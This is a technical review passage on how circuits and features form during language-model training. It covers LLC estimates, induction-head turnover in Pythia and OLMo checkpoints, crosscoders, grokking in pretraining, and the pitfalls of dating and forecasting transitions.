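Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves of individual tokens separated the digit positions, but POLCA also picked out carrying. This is good evidence that POLCA can find a skill that the loss on each example obscures. However, they already knew which skills to look for. POLCA also starts from the directions with the highest curvature, so it could miss a change that mainly affects degenerate directions.

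### How far to trust an LLC curve

The LLC is only defined at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. Lau and colleagues recovered known LLC values from trained networks. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they acknowledge that they can't explain why this works.

The pull can distort the estimate. For a loss of aw², the estimate becomes nβa/(2nβa + γ). Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 21.7 for the language model. With γ at 100, the estimate is 0.49 if a is 100, 0.25 if a is 2.3, and 0.02 if a is 0.1, although the true LLC is 1/2 in every case. A change in curvature can therefore change the estimate even if degeneracy stays the same.

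The settings in use vary widely:

| Study | Quantity | Samples | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | LLC, two-layer language model | 20 chains of 200 steps | 21.7 | 100 or 200 |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | LLC, addition modulo 53 | 500 from two chains | 2 | 5 |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | susceptibilities | 4 chains of 100 draws | 30 | 300 |
| Lee and colleagues | influence, Pythia-14M | 4 chains of 200 steps | 256 or 1,024 | 500 or 1,000 |

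Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in their text but 200 in a table. They found that batch size had little effect, and Lee and colleagues saw similar overall patterns across the settings in their row. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their LLC estimates are accurate, but they expect the order to be right, so a head with a higher estimate should have a higher LLC.

A simple calculation gives another reason not to take the values literally. Guessing evenly among the language model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of about 8.5. Unless the sampled weights have a higher loss than that, the estimate can't exceed about 185, whereas half the number of weights is about 1.5 million. It is safer to rely on the shape of the curve, and only on features that remain when γ and nβ are changed.

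Stages also don't correspond one to one with circuits. The induction circuit developed over three stages, and during one stage, LM2, the model both began using position in a new way and learned common sequences. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus, and they say the causal link between degeneracy and structure has not yet been established.

### From a stage to a named circuit

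A detected stage tells a researcher which checkpoints to examine. The work of identifying a circuit then goes as follows:

1. Repeat the LLC estimates with other sampler settings and training seeds, and keep only the boundaries that recur.
2. Compare predictions on the same text before and after the stage, and list the tokens that changed most. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model of Hoogland and colleagues showed the same improvement on "Dursley" that Olsson and colleagues had seen, which suggests induction.
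3. Write inputs that isolate the suspected pattern, such as repeated random tokens or nested brackets, and check that performance on them changes in the same stage.
4. Calculate refined coefficients to find the heads that changed, then examine their attention and which earlier heads they depend on.
5. Ablate those heads and patch the connections between them at checkpoints before, during and after the stage.
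6. Retrain with one proposed part clamped, or with the relevant data given more weight during the stage, and compare the result with a matched control.

If the circuit explains only some of the tokens from step 2, the researcher can repeat the later steps on the remaining tokens, because another circuit may have formed in the same stage.

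## Tracking circuits in the checkpoints of language models

A model trained on ordinary text learns many things at the same time, and nobody fully knows what the trained network computes. Researchers have no formula for the right logits, so they can't calculate a measure like restricted loss. They can still use ablation, path patching and head scores to find the components that a narrow task depends on. Studies that do this at many checkpoints suggest that a model can keep solving a task in much the same way while the heads involved change.

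### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the public checkpoints from 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- **Indirect object identification:** after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".
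- **Gendered pronouns:** the model should refer back to Paul as "he".
- **Greater-than:** if a war began in 1732 and ended in "17…", the next two digits should be above 32.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", not "is".

Each input has a corrupted partner that pushes the model towards a different answer. In the first task, for example, Mary gives the drink instead of John. At each checkpoint, the search goes as follows:

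1. For every connection between two components, estimate how much the loss would change if the connection carried its activation from the corrupted input. The estimate comes from gradients, so the number of passes through the model doesn't grow with its size.
2. Rank the connections by the size of this effect.
3. Keep the highest-ranked connections and give all the others their corrupted activations.
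4. Find the smallest set that preserves at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, using at most 5 per cent of all connections.

The search uses no information from the final checkpoint, so it can find heads that the model later stops using. Its results are only meaningful once the model can do the task.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Greater size even stopped helping at some point. On indirect object identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads behind each task set this limit, because these also appeared at similar times in models of different sizes:

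| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | continues a repeated pattern | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | at about the same time |
| Name-mover | attends to the right name and copies it | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | lowers the logit of an earlier word that the model already predicts strongly | 2 to 8 billion tokens, at varying speeds |

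Each type appeared just before or while performance improved on the task that uses it. All the models came from one family and trained on the same data, so the shared timing could be specific to that data and training schedule.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads gained and lost roles long after the model had learned the tasks, though performance hardly changed. One head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to perform the same role more strongly.

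To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model identifies the indirect object. Induction heads first detect that "John" has occurred twice. In most of the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, also help detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit for "John".

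They tested each step with path patching. For the link between S-inhibition heads and name-movers, they disrupted only what the S-inhibition heads send to the name-movers and measured how much performance fell. They divided this fall by the fall from disrupting everything that feeds into the name-movers. If the two falls were 1.5 and 2 logits, the score would be 75 per cent.

The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles, which is good evidence that the known algorithm kept operating but weaker evidence that the algorithm never changed. With a score of 50 per cent, another mechanism could also have been involved. Tigges and colleagues also began measuring only once all the expected types of head were present, so the scores can't show whether the model solved the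 task differently before that.

They also compared the sets of components directly. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, but the pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training. Some of this variation may come from the search, because a component whose connections rank near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in their estimated effects, and the indirect-object test used only 70 examples.

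### Early recall and low overlap

In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Xu measured the turnover of induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The preprint describes ten checkpoints per model, but its limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

The inputs were 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens with the form "… A B … A". For each head, Xu divided the attention from the last A to B by the average attention to other positions, and counted the head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50. Xu used similar ratios to identify heads that attend to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token of the text.

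Xu screened all heads independently at each checkpoint, and the results seem contradictory at first:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads at the end | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| About two-thirds of these present by | 6 billion tokens (2%) | 10 billion (0.3%) | 41 billion (0.8%) |
| All of these present by | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| Overlap of first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

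The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either. Suppose the early circuit contains heads A, B, C, D and E, and the final one contains A, B and F. Two of the three final heads are already present, so early recall is 67 per cent. But the circuits share only two of six heads, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Recall is higher because it doesn't count C, D and E, which later drop out.

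Pythia 1B's reported figures fit this example exactly, with three heads dropping out and one joining. OLMo 1B reached the same overlap without losing any heads, which would happen if two more heads later joined a single early one. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had ratios of 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, but 3 and 1 at the end. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cut-offs from 30 to 100, so the choice of cut-off does not fully explain why it was low.

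With so few heads, one head can change these percentages a lot. Two-thirds of OLMoE's four heads isn't a whole number, and it is unclear from the paper whether two or three were present at 41 billion tokens. Each model also comes from a single training run, so another seed might show more or less turnover.

The formation dates are also uncertain. The main comparison includes no Pythia 1B checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and it dates the circuit's formation to the later one. But when Xu tested the noise in the attention ratio at a different set of checkpoints, the highest induction ratio was already 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so at least one induction head had probably formed by then. The early heads at that point might also differ from those in the comparison.

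### A signal before the attention pattern

Xu also tested whether a head's output changes before its attention does, using the participation ratio:

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the ratio is 4. If one has 97 per cent and three have 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2.

In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the participation ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. The head's attention ratio was still 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and had reached 172 by 6.3 billion. The head's output therefore became more varied before the head reached the induction threshold. Because the checkpoints are far apart, the lead could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 47 in tokens.

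In all ten final induction heads, the participation ratio rose at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the threshold. The ratio also rises in heads that take up other roles, so a rise alone doesn't identify an induction head. It can suggest which heads to examine, but determining what they do requires looking at their attention and the effect of ablating them.

### What becomes of heads that drop out

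A head that no longer passes the induction screen may still contribute to induction. Xu therefore set groups of heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the "A B … A" task. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers.

When the circuit formed in Pythia 1B, removing the three heads that later dropped out of it lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing them had almost no effect. They had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains.

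One of OLMoE's former induction heads also became an attention sink and stopped mattering. The model's two strongest early heads instead began to attend to the current token's earlier occurrence. Although the induction ratio of one of these heads had fallen to 1, removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Another head had attended to earlier occurrences throughout training and never passed the induction screen, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

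So the screen can miss part of the circuit, and some apparent turnover is components changing roles within it. The evidence for this comes only from OLMoE. Final accuracy on the artificial task was also only 4 to 5 per cent before any ablation. A single random control could shift it by several percentage points, so Xu used four to eight controls for each test.

Attention sinks became common only after induction heads had appeared. In OLMo 1B, three induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, but sinks made up only 7 per cent of all heads at 117 billion. At the next checkpoint, 264 billion, they made up 70 per cent. Xu calls this a sharp transition, though the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart. Once a head became a sink it remained one, so not every kind of head turns over as induction heads do.

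### Recalling facts in OLMo-7B

In factual recall, the model can't get the answer from the context. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*. It analysed about 40 checkpoints, most of them 21 billion tokens apart and within the first 838 billion tokens of training. The last checkpoint was the finished model, at about 2.7 trillion tokens.

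They traced each prediction backwards through the model, rather than corrupting inputs, and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified each component by whether the model used it for most kinds of token, for subjects and answers, for the answers to one type of question, or for the answer to a particular fact.

The model reached 80 per cent accuracy on locations by 104 billion tokens, but needed 293 billion for names of people. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads, which were the large majority at first, rose from 94 to 233, while heads specific to particular answers rose from 11 to 99.

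General heads were also more stable, keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next in 95 per cent of cases. Heads specific to particular answers kept theirs in 48 per cent of cases, became inactive in 29 per cent, and moved to a role covering a whole type of question in 21 per cent.

The definitions exaggerate this difference. A head counts as specific to a type of question if the model uses it for more than a tenth of the answers. With 17 facts that have one-token answers, a head that has no broader role counts as specific to an answer if the model uses it for one fact, but as specific to the type of question if the model uses it for two. One borderline connection can therefore change the head's category.

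Hakimi and colleagues also point out that the answer-specific heads of the finished model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with those of the previous checkpoint. But the two checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly heads change.

The MLP layers looked steadier than the attention heads, and most remained general throughout. But each of the 32 layers was classified as a whole, and its thousands of neurons could change roles without affecting that classification. The threshold was also higher for MLP layers (0.9) than for heads (0.1). Hakimi and colleagues caution that both choices could affect the comparison.

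### One dictionary for many checkpoints

An attention head can do several jobs, and a single job can be spread across several heads, so some researchers track features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some property of the text, such as the presence of a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them.

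*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to identify when concepts emerge across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. Following one feature through training is harder if each checkpoint has its own dictionary of features, because feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in the next. Matching features afterwards is error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* notes, because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

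A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used this method on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For a token x, let a_t(x) be the activation at checkpoint t. The crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b) and â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + d_t.

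The encoder matrices E_t combine the activations from all checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, f(x). The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each checkpoint's decoder matrix D_t then uses the shared list to approximate that checkpoint's activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with both each feature's strength and the length of its decoder vector. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on some token, and its decoder vectors at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). It contributes nothing at the first checkpoint, (1, 0) at the second and (0, 2) at the third. The feature appears between the first and second checkpoints, then its decoder vector doubles in length and rotates by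 90 degrees. If the vector later shrank to almost zero, the feature would have decayed.

As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the feature's decoder vector, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier to detect. An ablation is still needed to establish that the model uses a feature.

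### When features appear and fade

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. Some existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions also changed around that step, and those from before it were nearly at right angles to those from after it.

Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Because 20 of the checkpoints come before step 10,000, this isn't the same as 60 per cent of training. But even a feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end covers only 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent, so these features lasted about as long as they could.

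Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation in when features peak. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000.

Induction heads in the smaller Pythia models formed soon after step 1,000, much earlier than these induction features. An induction feature is a signal in a middle layer that a repeated pattern is present, not the head that finds the pattern, so the step at which one forms shouldn't be used to date the other.

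Ge and colleagues also ablated features in Pythia-160M, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Three of these phrase features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so contributions can shift between features as well as between heads.

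In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm performance on grammatical agreement at each checkpoint, then divided the size of each effect by the feature's total across the checkpoints. Effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 would give shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The shares show when a feature matters most to the task, which the length of its decoder vector can't show. But they ignore whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both.

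After 1 billion training tokens, Pythia 1B relied on many features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, it had broader features, including one for plural nouns that describe people. Accuracy barely changed after that, but new features continued to appear, such as one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, several single-language features were replaced by features shared between languages. By the end of training, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had come to overlap more, while those for Hindi and Arabic remained more separate.

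Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by reading the text that activated them most, a method they acknowledge is partly subjective. Features from early checkpoints were also harder to interpret, which could make early learning look more primitive than it was.

A crosscoder can also represent one gradually changing feature as two, because it assumes that a feature responds to the same tokens at every checkpoint. If a detector for "woman" gradually broadened to cover people in general, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another growing. Reading the activating text separately at each checkpoint would help reveal such cases.

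### Does grokking happen during pretraining?

Language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise a fixed dataset and then generalise. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless claim that a local form of grokking occurs in OLMoE. In their account, the model moves from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of text, and they found no point at which it did so for all of them at once.

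They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and took 10,000 training samples from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They counted a sample as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped test questions by when the model, after a little extra training to follow instructions, began to answer them correctly and consistently. They then paired groups of training samples with groups of similar questions. In the pairs they plotted for mathematics, the training loss levelled off well before the test accuracy rose, and the delay was longer for samples learned later.

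This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because a low loss doesn't show that the model stored the text. The model could instead have learned to predict text of that kind. Li and colleagues accept that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has seen it, and attribute this to the model combining what it learned from other text. In modular addition, a high loss on unseen sums rules out that explanation. The equivalent test here would compare the loss on the training samples with the loss on similar documents left out of training.

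The sudden rise in test accuracy is also partly a result of how the questions are grouped. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer consistently at step 500,000, its accuracy has to reach 100 per cent at that step. Pairing the training samples with unrelated questions would show whether similarity affects the delay.

Finally, predicting the training text and answering questions are different tasks. A model could learn to predict mathematical text early and take much longer to learn to solve problems, even if it never had a memorising circuit for a general one to replace.

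Li and colleagues also measured how OLMoE routes tokens. In each layer, the model sends a token through a few of 64 small networks called experts. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, different samples increasingly used similar sequences of experts. Across checkpoints, the difference between these sequences correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, whereas training loss was a much less consistent guide. However, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over ten or fewer checkpoints. The sequences were also very similar at the start of training, before the model could do anything useful, so similarity alone doesn't indicate generalisation.

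The measurements support the claim that the model's internal processing keeps changing after the loss on a sample has settled. Bayazit and colleagues found that features also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Neither study identified both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit for the same examples, or showed one overtaking the other. Grokking, in the sense used for modular addition, therefore remains unproven in language-model pretraining.

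### A procedure for changing circuits

To follow a circuit whose heads may change, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task with normal and corrupted inputs, and measure performance at every available checkpoint. Look for circuits only where the model performs clearly better than chance.
2. Find the circuit from scratch at each checkpoint, with the same inputs and thresholds.
3. Divide the inputs into two halves and repeat the search on each. If the two circuits from one checkpoint have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6, a similarity of 0.5 between checkpoints is weak evidence of turnover.
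4. Score every head in the model for each relevant function, including those outside the circuit. For induction, this means attention to the previous token, to earlier copies of the current token, and to the token that followed them. Add a score for attention to the first token to detect sinks.
5. Match components by function instead of by layer and head number. Report how many heads stayed, left, joined or changed roles, along with recall and Jaccard similarity.
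6. Ablate the heads that stayed, left and joined as separate groups, at both the early and the late checkpoint. Compare each group with several random groups from the same layers.
7. Use path patching to test whether the connections between functions are the same. Work out the early circuit independently too, because tests designed for the final algorithm can miss a different one.
8. If the heads don't explain the change, train a crosscoder on a few checkpoints from before, during and after it, and ablate the features that appear or fade.

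To find out what causes a change, researchers still have to alter the training run, as Chen, Luo and Pan did with Pythia's data.

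## Judging a claim about when a circuit formed

A claim that a circuit formed at step 5,000 depends on the score, the cut-off, the components measured and the training run. Changing any of these can move the estimate by thousands of steps, so before accepting the claim, a reader needs to know how far the estimate would move.

### The score and the axis

An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens right, with the same independent chance of success on each:

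| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten right** | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the rate of getting all ten tokens right rises more than fivefold. The increase looks even sharper when a benchmark reports only pass or fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of model size but becomes a step from 0 to 1 once a threshold is applied.

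Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument against claims that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some jumps could be real. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints of one model.

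Several replies show that some jumps remain when performance is measured with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on multiple-choice exams by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both scores began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks with jumps under continuous scores, including modular arithmetic.

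Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Even a genuine jump in behaviour doesn't show when the circuit formed. In Singh and colleagues' induction experiments, the loss is continuous but still drops suddenly, because it depends on several parts that grow together.

How sudden a change looks also depends on the plot's horizontal axis. Fuentes and colleagues found that the circuit fraction in the modular addition transformer took 6,000 epochs to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. That rise fills 43 per cent of the width of a plot that ends at epoch 14,000, but only 15 per cent of one that ends at epoch 40,000. Researchers can check a claim of suddenness by plotting a continuous score on a linear axis and counting the updates between 10 and 90 per cent of the total change.

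### The cut-off

The circuit forms 4,000 epochs before the network gets half of the unseen sums right if the cut-off for the circuit fraction is 0.1, and 2,000 epochs afterwards if the cut-off is 0.9.

Any claim that one event comes before another depends on two cut-offs, one for each event. A low cut-off for the circuit and a high one for behaviour will lengthen the measured gap between them. Studies also define grokking differently. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, use the first step at which test accuracy passes 99 per cent. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98 per cent at three evaluations in a row, because accuracy can swing above and below the cut-off when the learning rate is high.

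Cut-offs set relative to a run's own values can fail without warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first dated an ability in the Pythia models to the point when its score passed half of the run's maximum, but one outlier late in training made this rule fail. For example, if a score levels off at 10 but a single late checkpoint gives 25, the cut-off becomes 12.5 and the ability seems to appear only at that checkpoint.

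Percentages of the total change have a similar weakness, because they mean very little when the total is tiny. Fuentes and colleagues also measured how strongly the network distorts small circles of inputs at each key frequency. They decided in advance that, at four of the five frequencies, at least 60 per cent of the change in distortion had to come before generalisation. All five passed, but at k = 52 distortion changed by only about 0.0035 over the whole run. Without that frequency, four out of four passed in the main analysis and three out of four with a different time window.

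A claim is safer if it gives the dates for a low, a middle and a high cut-off, all in absolute units. If the order of events differs between cut-offs, the evidence supports only the claim that the events overlapped.

### Measures built from the finished circuit

Restricted loss keeps only the final key frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the network solved part of the task differently earlier in training. For example, the network that He and colleagues studied at first got most unseen pairs right just by ignoring the order of the two numbers.

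It is a warning sign if the full network does better on unseen inputs than the part the measure keeps, because something outside the final circuit must be helping.

The last checkpoint can also be a poor reference. Howe found that the highest induction score in Pythia-70M fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. A researcher who defined the circuit from the final weights would start with a weakened version of it.

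Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuit separately at each checkpoint, which can reveal components that later drop out. This method can distinguish a checkpoint with no circuit from one with a different circuit. In modular addition, a researcher could compute restricted loss using the five strongest frequencies at each checkpoint instead of the final five. If this loss falls much earlier than the ordinary restricted loss, the network probably used other frequencies first.

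A fresh search has its own bias, because the five strongest of 56 frequencies will look better than five fixed in advance, even in an untrained network. Running the same search on the weights at epoch 0 gives a baseline. The search must also cover other kinds of solution, because looking only at frequencies can't reveal a circuit that doesn't use them.

### How much runs differ

Howe trained 30 small transformers on the same synthetic language, changing only the seed. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took 31% longer than the fastest. For modular addition with a weight decay of 1, Wang and colleagues report that generalisation came at step 3,398 on average, plus or minus 361. If 361 is the standard deviation, a difference of 500 steps between one ordinary run and one altered run would be unsurprising even if the alteration had no effect.

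The random seed can also change the outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different seeds by the largest loss on any token in the answer. Although this score is continuous, the results fell into separate clusters. An average across seeds can then match none of the runs. For example, if five runs reach 100 per cent accuracy and five stay at zero, the mean is 50 per cent.

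In the PolyPythias, abilities generally emerged at similar stages of training across seeds, but Barez and colleagues note that some runs differed substantially. A study should therefore show every run, including those in which the circuit never formed, because leaving those out makes the circuit seem to form earlier than it typically does.

The order of events can vary less between runs than their dates do. In all 30 of Howe's runs, the previous-token head passed its cut-off before induction emerged. Comparing events within each run tests their order directly, whereas comparing average dates can hide runs with the opposite order.

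### What replaces an ablated part

The damage from an ablation depends on the replacement. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the right answer is yes and 9 when it is no, and the two are equally common. A later component subtracts 10 and multiplies the result by 5 to get the logit for yes, while the logit for no stays at 0. The three usual replacements give:

| Replacement | New output | Accuracy | Loss |
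|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | 100% | 0.007 |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| Mean | 10 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Resampled from a random input | 11 or 9 at random | 50% | 2.5 |

All three replacements remove the same yes-or-no signal from the component's output. Replacing the output with zero also removes the constant 10 that the later component relies on, so the model becomes extremely confident in one answer. Replacing it with its mean keeps that constant. Resampling keeps the output realistic but gives the later component the wrong signal half the time.

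A mean activation can also be unrealistic. In the modular addition network, numbers correspond to points spread evenly around a circle, and the average of those points is the centre, which corresponds to no number. Resampling avoids this problem. The corrupted inputs used by Tigges and colleagues are a more targeted form of resampling, because they change only the detail under study. If a component matters under zero ablation but hardly at all under mean ablation or resampling, the model may need only the component's usual background output.

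Removing any part of a network can hurt its performance, so the effect of removing a proposed circuit also needs to be compared with the effect of removing random parts of the same type, number and size. A proposed circuit that is no different from these random controls will still have the largest effect one time in five if there are four controls, and one time in twenty if there are 19.

Measurements that don't involve ablation also need controls. In the network that Fuentes and colleagues studied, the five key frequencies had median distortions between 0.302 and 0.435. The median for 20 random planes of matching size was 0.697, but three of those planes fell within the range of the key frequencies. A comparison with one random plane could have missed the difference.

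### Explaining a transition and predicting it

A measure can explain a transition afterwards without predicting it. Restricted loss, for example, can only be computed once the run is over, because it depends on the final key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict the step at which the transition would happen, and Barez and colleagues write that nearly all evidence for early warnings is still retrospective.

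To test a forecast, a researcher has to fix the forecasting rule before seeing the run. The test also has to include runs without a transition, because otherwise a rule that always predicts one would look perfect.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would grok. Their method doesn't predict how long grokking will be delayed. According to Howe, they also didn't report how far in advance the method predicts grokking when the rate of false alarms is controlled.

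The spectral method of Wang and colleagues tracks the log-probabilities of the right answers on 100 training examples. Over short windows, it fits a linear rule that predicts how their distribution will change. A large error suggests that the network is entering a transition, and an alarm follows when the error exceeds a chosen multiple of the run's baseline. On runs with new seeds, they found:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
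|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Across all cut-offs, the method ranks a random grokking run above a random non-grokking run about 93 per cent of the time. This figure makes the method look much better than the results of any single rule do. The middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose, gave ten alarms, and four were right. An alarm therefore raised the chance of grokking only from 29 to 40 per cent. On another group of runs, with seeds the researchers had used before, the same rule gave no alarm for any of the networks that grokked.

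Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the length of the delay instead. They assume that the squared weight norm V shrinks exponentially after memorisation and that the network generalises when V reaches a threshold V*. This gives

delay ≈ ln(V at memorisation / V*) / (2κηλ),

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and κ a correction for AdamW, about 0.24 in one-layer transformers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a fivefold fall in V would take about 3,350 steps.

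They set κ and V* using one combination of settings, then predicted 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7 per cent, close to the variation of about 20 per cent between seeds. It rose to 23.3 per cent over 46 runs that included other architectures and tasks. The formula applies only to networks that grok, so these errors don't count cases where it would predict grokking in a network that never groks.

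The evidence for a threshold is weaker. None of the six networks grokked when the researchers froze the norm or removed weight decay after memorisation. But Truong, Doan and colleagues found that networks held at a high norm still grokked, though much later, so some of the six may have needed more time.

Howe ran the strictest tests, using a rule for forecasting when induction will emerge. The rule gives an alarm when a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10, and forecasts that induction will emerge 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. The forecasts were right in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a different synthetic language. There were no false alarms in six runs where induction could not form.

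A rule based on training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, compared with 975. A rule can correlate highly with the timing of a transition by detecting it as it happens, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the rule can predict the transition in advance.

Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. The rule gave a false alarm in each of the ten runs where induction could not form. Also requiring an early sign of copying at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms.

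Halving the learning rate or the batch size also made the gap between alarm and induction about 2.3 times as long. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and induction fell within it in all five runs of another blind test. Five out of five would happen about a third of the time even if the range covered only 80 per cent of runs. The range is also wide. For an alarm at step 5,400, it runs from step 5,994 to step 7,344, which is about three-quarters of the whole spread across the 30 seeds. Howe worked alone and registered the predictions in a personal repository, so an independent test would be valuable.

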